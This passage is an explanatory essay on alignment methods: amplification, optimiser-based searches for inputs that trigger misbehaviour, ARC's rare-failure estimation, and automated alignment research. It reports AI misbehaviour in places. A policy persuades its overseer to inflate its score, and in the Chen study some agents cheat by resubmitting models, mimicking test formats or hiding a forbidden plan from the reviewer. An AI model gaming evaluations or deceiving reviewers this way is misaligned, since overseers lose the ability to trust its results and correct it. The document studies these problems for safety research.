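*Iterated amplification* uses the current model to help a person produce better training answers than the model could give alone. The person splits a question that is too hard to answer directly into easier ones, gives those to copies of the model, and combines the results. Developers then train the model to produce the combined answer in a single step, and the person uses the improved model for harder questions. If each round doubled the size of the task the model could handle, ten rounds would take it from summarising a page to summarising a book of about a thousand pages.

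The target depends on the latest model's answers, so it changes every round. Opt maximises one fixed function per call, so each round would need its own call, while the unaligned design needs only two in total. Christiano notes that the overhead might be acceptable if each policy had twice as many bits as the one overseeing it, since the last call would then account for about half of the total resources used. But he thinks a solution for Opt is more likely to avoid amplification altogether.

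A single objective could score a policy by how well its answers match those of a person who consults the policy. Opt would then also choose the advice the person receives, and a policy that persuaded the person to agree with its answers would get the highest possible score.

Gradient descent and evolution strategies suit amplification better because they change a model in small steps, so the current model can help grade the next one. A commenter asked what would stop an update from making the model worse at grading. Christiano suggested training it on both the tasks people care about and the smaller questions that arise during grading, for example half on each. He acknowledged that the smaller questions change during training, and that learning both must not be much harder than learning the main task alone.

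### Searching for inputs that make a policy misbehave

Opt can test a finished policy more thoroughly than any sample of inputs. The developers write a checking program that runs the policy on an input and returns 1 if the policy misbehaves and 0 if it doesn't. Then they use Opt to find the input with the highest score. There are about 10^301 inputs of 1,000 bits, but the call to Opt takes only as much computation as a thousand runs of the checker. If the highest score is 0, no input of that length makes the policy misbehave.

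Using Opt to search for inputs that make a policy behave badly would catch even well-hidden bad behavior. Suppose a policy behaves badly only when it is given one of the two 300-digit prime factors of a number that nobody knows how to factor. No ordinary test would include that input, but Opt would find it.

Developers would prefer to ask for a policy that has no such inputs. But to score a single policy, the scorer would have to search all possible inputs for a bad one. It would need to call Opt to do this efficiently, and Opt accepts only scorers that are ordinary programs, which can't call Opt. Without Opt, the scorer would have to try all 10^301 inputs for every policy.

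In complexity theory, the question "Is there an input on which this policy misbehaves?" belongs to *NP*, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. The question "Is there a policy that behaves well on every input?" belongs to a class called Σ₂P, because confirming that a proposed policy works means ruling out every bad input. Opt solves problems in NP, while debate and amplification correspond to higher classes. In debate, for example, the best answer depends on the best objection, which depends on the best reply.

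One commenter observed that developers can still build a system that, at worst, does nothing. They find a policy, use Opt to search for an input on which it behaves badly, and run the policy only if no such input exists. If Opt finds a bad input, they could also add it to the scorer and search for another policy, but the new policy may fail on a different input, and each round takes more calls to Opt.

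Another commenter applied the same classes to alignment research. A flaw in a proposed design has a short demonstration, but there may be no short proof that every design is unsafe, so alignment could be impossible without anyone ever finding an argument that shows this. In cryptography, people trust a cipher because many experts have failed to break it, even without a proof that it is secure. Christiano replied that when a design problem is impossible, there is often an argument showing why, though he granted that this isn't guaranteed.

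The more serious objection concerns the program that checks for bad behaviour. A program returned by Opt might be inner misaligned, meaning that it scores well while pursuing an aim of its own. Christiano argued that searching for inputs that make it behave badly would reveal this, so he expected inner alignment to be possible too if people could specify good behaviour in this setting. A critic doubted that anyone could write one program that recognises bad behaviour on every input. If only human researchers can recognise it, Opt has no score to maximise in that search.

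Christiano answered that he hoped to get the checker mostly from Opt as well, perhaps by having the original call return the policy together with helper programs that make it easier to inspect. That again requires an objective that rewards honest help. A checker is easy to write for narrow properties, such as whether a controller ever sets a motor above its speed limit, but much harder to write for whether a business plan would deceive its investors.

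### Searching for alignment itself

The search might find the missing theory. One proposal starts with many small simulated grid worlds. In some of them, an agent's task is to make as many blue blocks as possible, but these worlds also contain mirrors, and the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. The scorer has access to the whole grid and counts the real blocks. A search then looks for a program, at most a few pages long, that does well in all the worlds. Researchers read the program, hoping to find a general principle for pursuing real blocks rather than the appearance of blocks.

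The method might rediscover known ideas. Given 100 two-player games, for example, it should arrive at the standard rule of choosing the move whose worst outcome is best. But the method assumes that the property being sought has a simple core, which critics doubt is true of honesty or willingness to accept correction. Without something like Opt, the search might also need an AI so advanced that the theory would come too late. The scorer works only because the designers know exactly what is in each world.

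The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a more developed plan for failures too rare to show up in tests. If a model fails catastrophically once in a billion uses, testers would need about three billion random trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it fail. ARC wants to estimate such probabilities from the model's weights, without waiting for examples, and then train the model to lower the estimate.

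For simple networks with random weights, ARC has a method that calculates the average output more efficiently than running the network on a sample of inputs. Trained models have structure that this method would miss. ARC plans to record that structure as it forms during training, because most cryptographers believe that a finished program can be scrambled so that reading it reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. An ARC researcher, writing in a personal capacity, says the group doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of recording structure this way.

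Even a perfect estimator needs a definition of what to estimate. ARC's list of ingredients includes "something to align to", a mathematically defined function that scores the goodness of a model's outputs or of states of the world. The function may be too slow to use in practice. The researcher calls this ingredient the most neglected part of the agenda. He favours an AI that helps people stay safe and learn, and defers to their later judgement on hard questions. Like Opt's answering policy, the function would need to distinguish actions that make the world better from actions that persuade the user it is better.

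### Automated alignment researchers

Searching for a remedy works when people can already measure the failure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and saw its scores before trying again. They could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and the evaluation rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

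Each failure had three to five tests. For each test, the researchers calculated the fraction by which a method closed the gap between the original score and a perfect score, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and none of it on the third therefore scored zero. The table shows the best results from the paper's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

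| Failure | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% |
| Jailbreaks (obeying disguised harmful requests) | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy (giving in to the user's mistaken beliefs) | 26% |

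The top method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and most reduced the misbehaviour in conversations with an AI auditor that invented new situations. Searching against a single test did not produce a method that generalised, so the variety of tests mattered.

The agents also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which people had submitted any. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that agents outperformed people at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision,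 another problem with a clear measure of success.

As a side effect, all ten winning methods lowered scores on a test of following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The safeguard missed these drops because it could reliably detect only those larger than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Other agents imitated the format of a test or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, but more persistent cheating might have been harder to catch.

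In a trial closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it raised the model's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. The score covers the ten chosen failures, so it doesn't establish that the model was nearly as well aligned in general as the released version.

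### Failures without a test

Chen and colleagues point out that agents have no score to improve if no test exists. A failure may be too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for it, or it may appear only after days of work. Someone has to notice such a failure before a search can work on it, and a model that passes every existing test may still have it.

Researchers can write more tests. Christiano thinks they can almost certainly reproduce reward hacking in the laboratory and measure whether a remedy works. If deceptive alignment is a real problem, he gives better than even odds that they can study it the same way.

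Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are more worried about the judgements that remain after testing. Someone has to decide whether results from an artificial test apply to a much more capable model, and releasing that model to find out would not be safe. If developers train AI systems to do research by rewarding human approval, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. This is over-optimisation applied to research, and it can happen even if the AI doesn't want to deceive anyone.

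Combining evidence from several studies is also difficult. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten depend on the same assumption, and it has a 5 per cent chance of being false and invalidating them all, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5 per cent. AI-written studies may share more hidden assumptions than human-written ones, because copies of the same model wrote them.

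Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate or amplification can fix this in their current forms. Both are meant to break a question into parts that a person can judge, but some parts will still need difficult judgements, such as how relevant one experiment is. Debate also treats a claim as a chain of deductions, whereas a safety assessment combines many uncertain and related pieces of evidence.

In a 2025 essay, Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about automating alignment research in stages. He separates empirical research, which experiments can check, from conceptual research, which people evaluate mainly by thinking about it. He would automate the empirical part first and use it to improve the tools for judging the rest, including debate and methods for detecting deception. He still considers failure plausible, partly because developers may not allow enough time.

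Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing these tools on questions that experts can answer but non-experts find hard. Non-experts would answer with the help of debate or another aid, and researchers would compare their answers with the experts' to see how much it helped. Researchers would still have to judge whether the aid works equally well on questions that no expert can answer.
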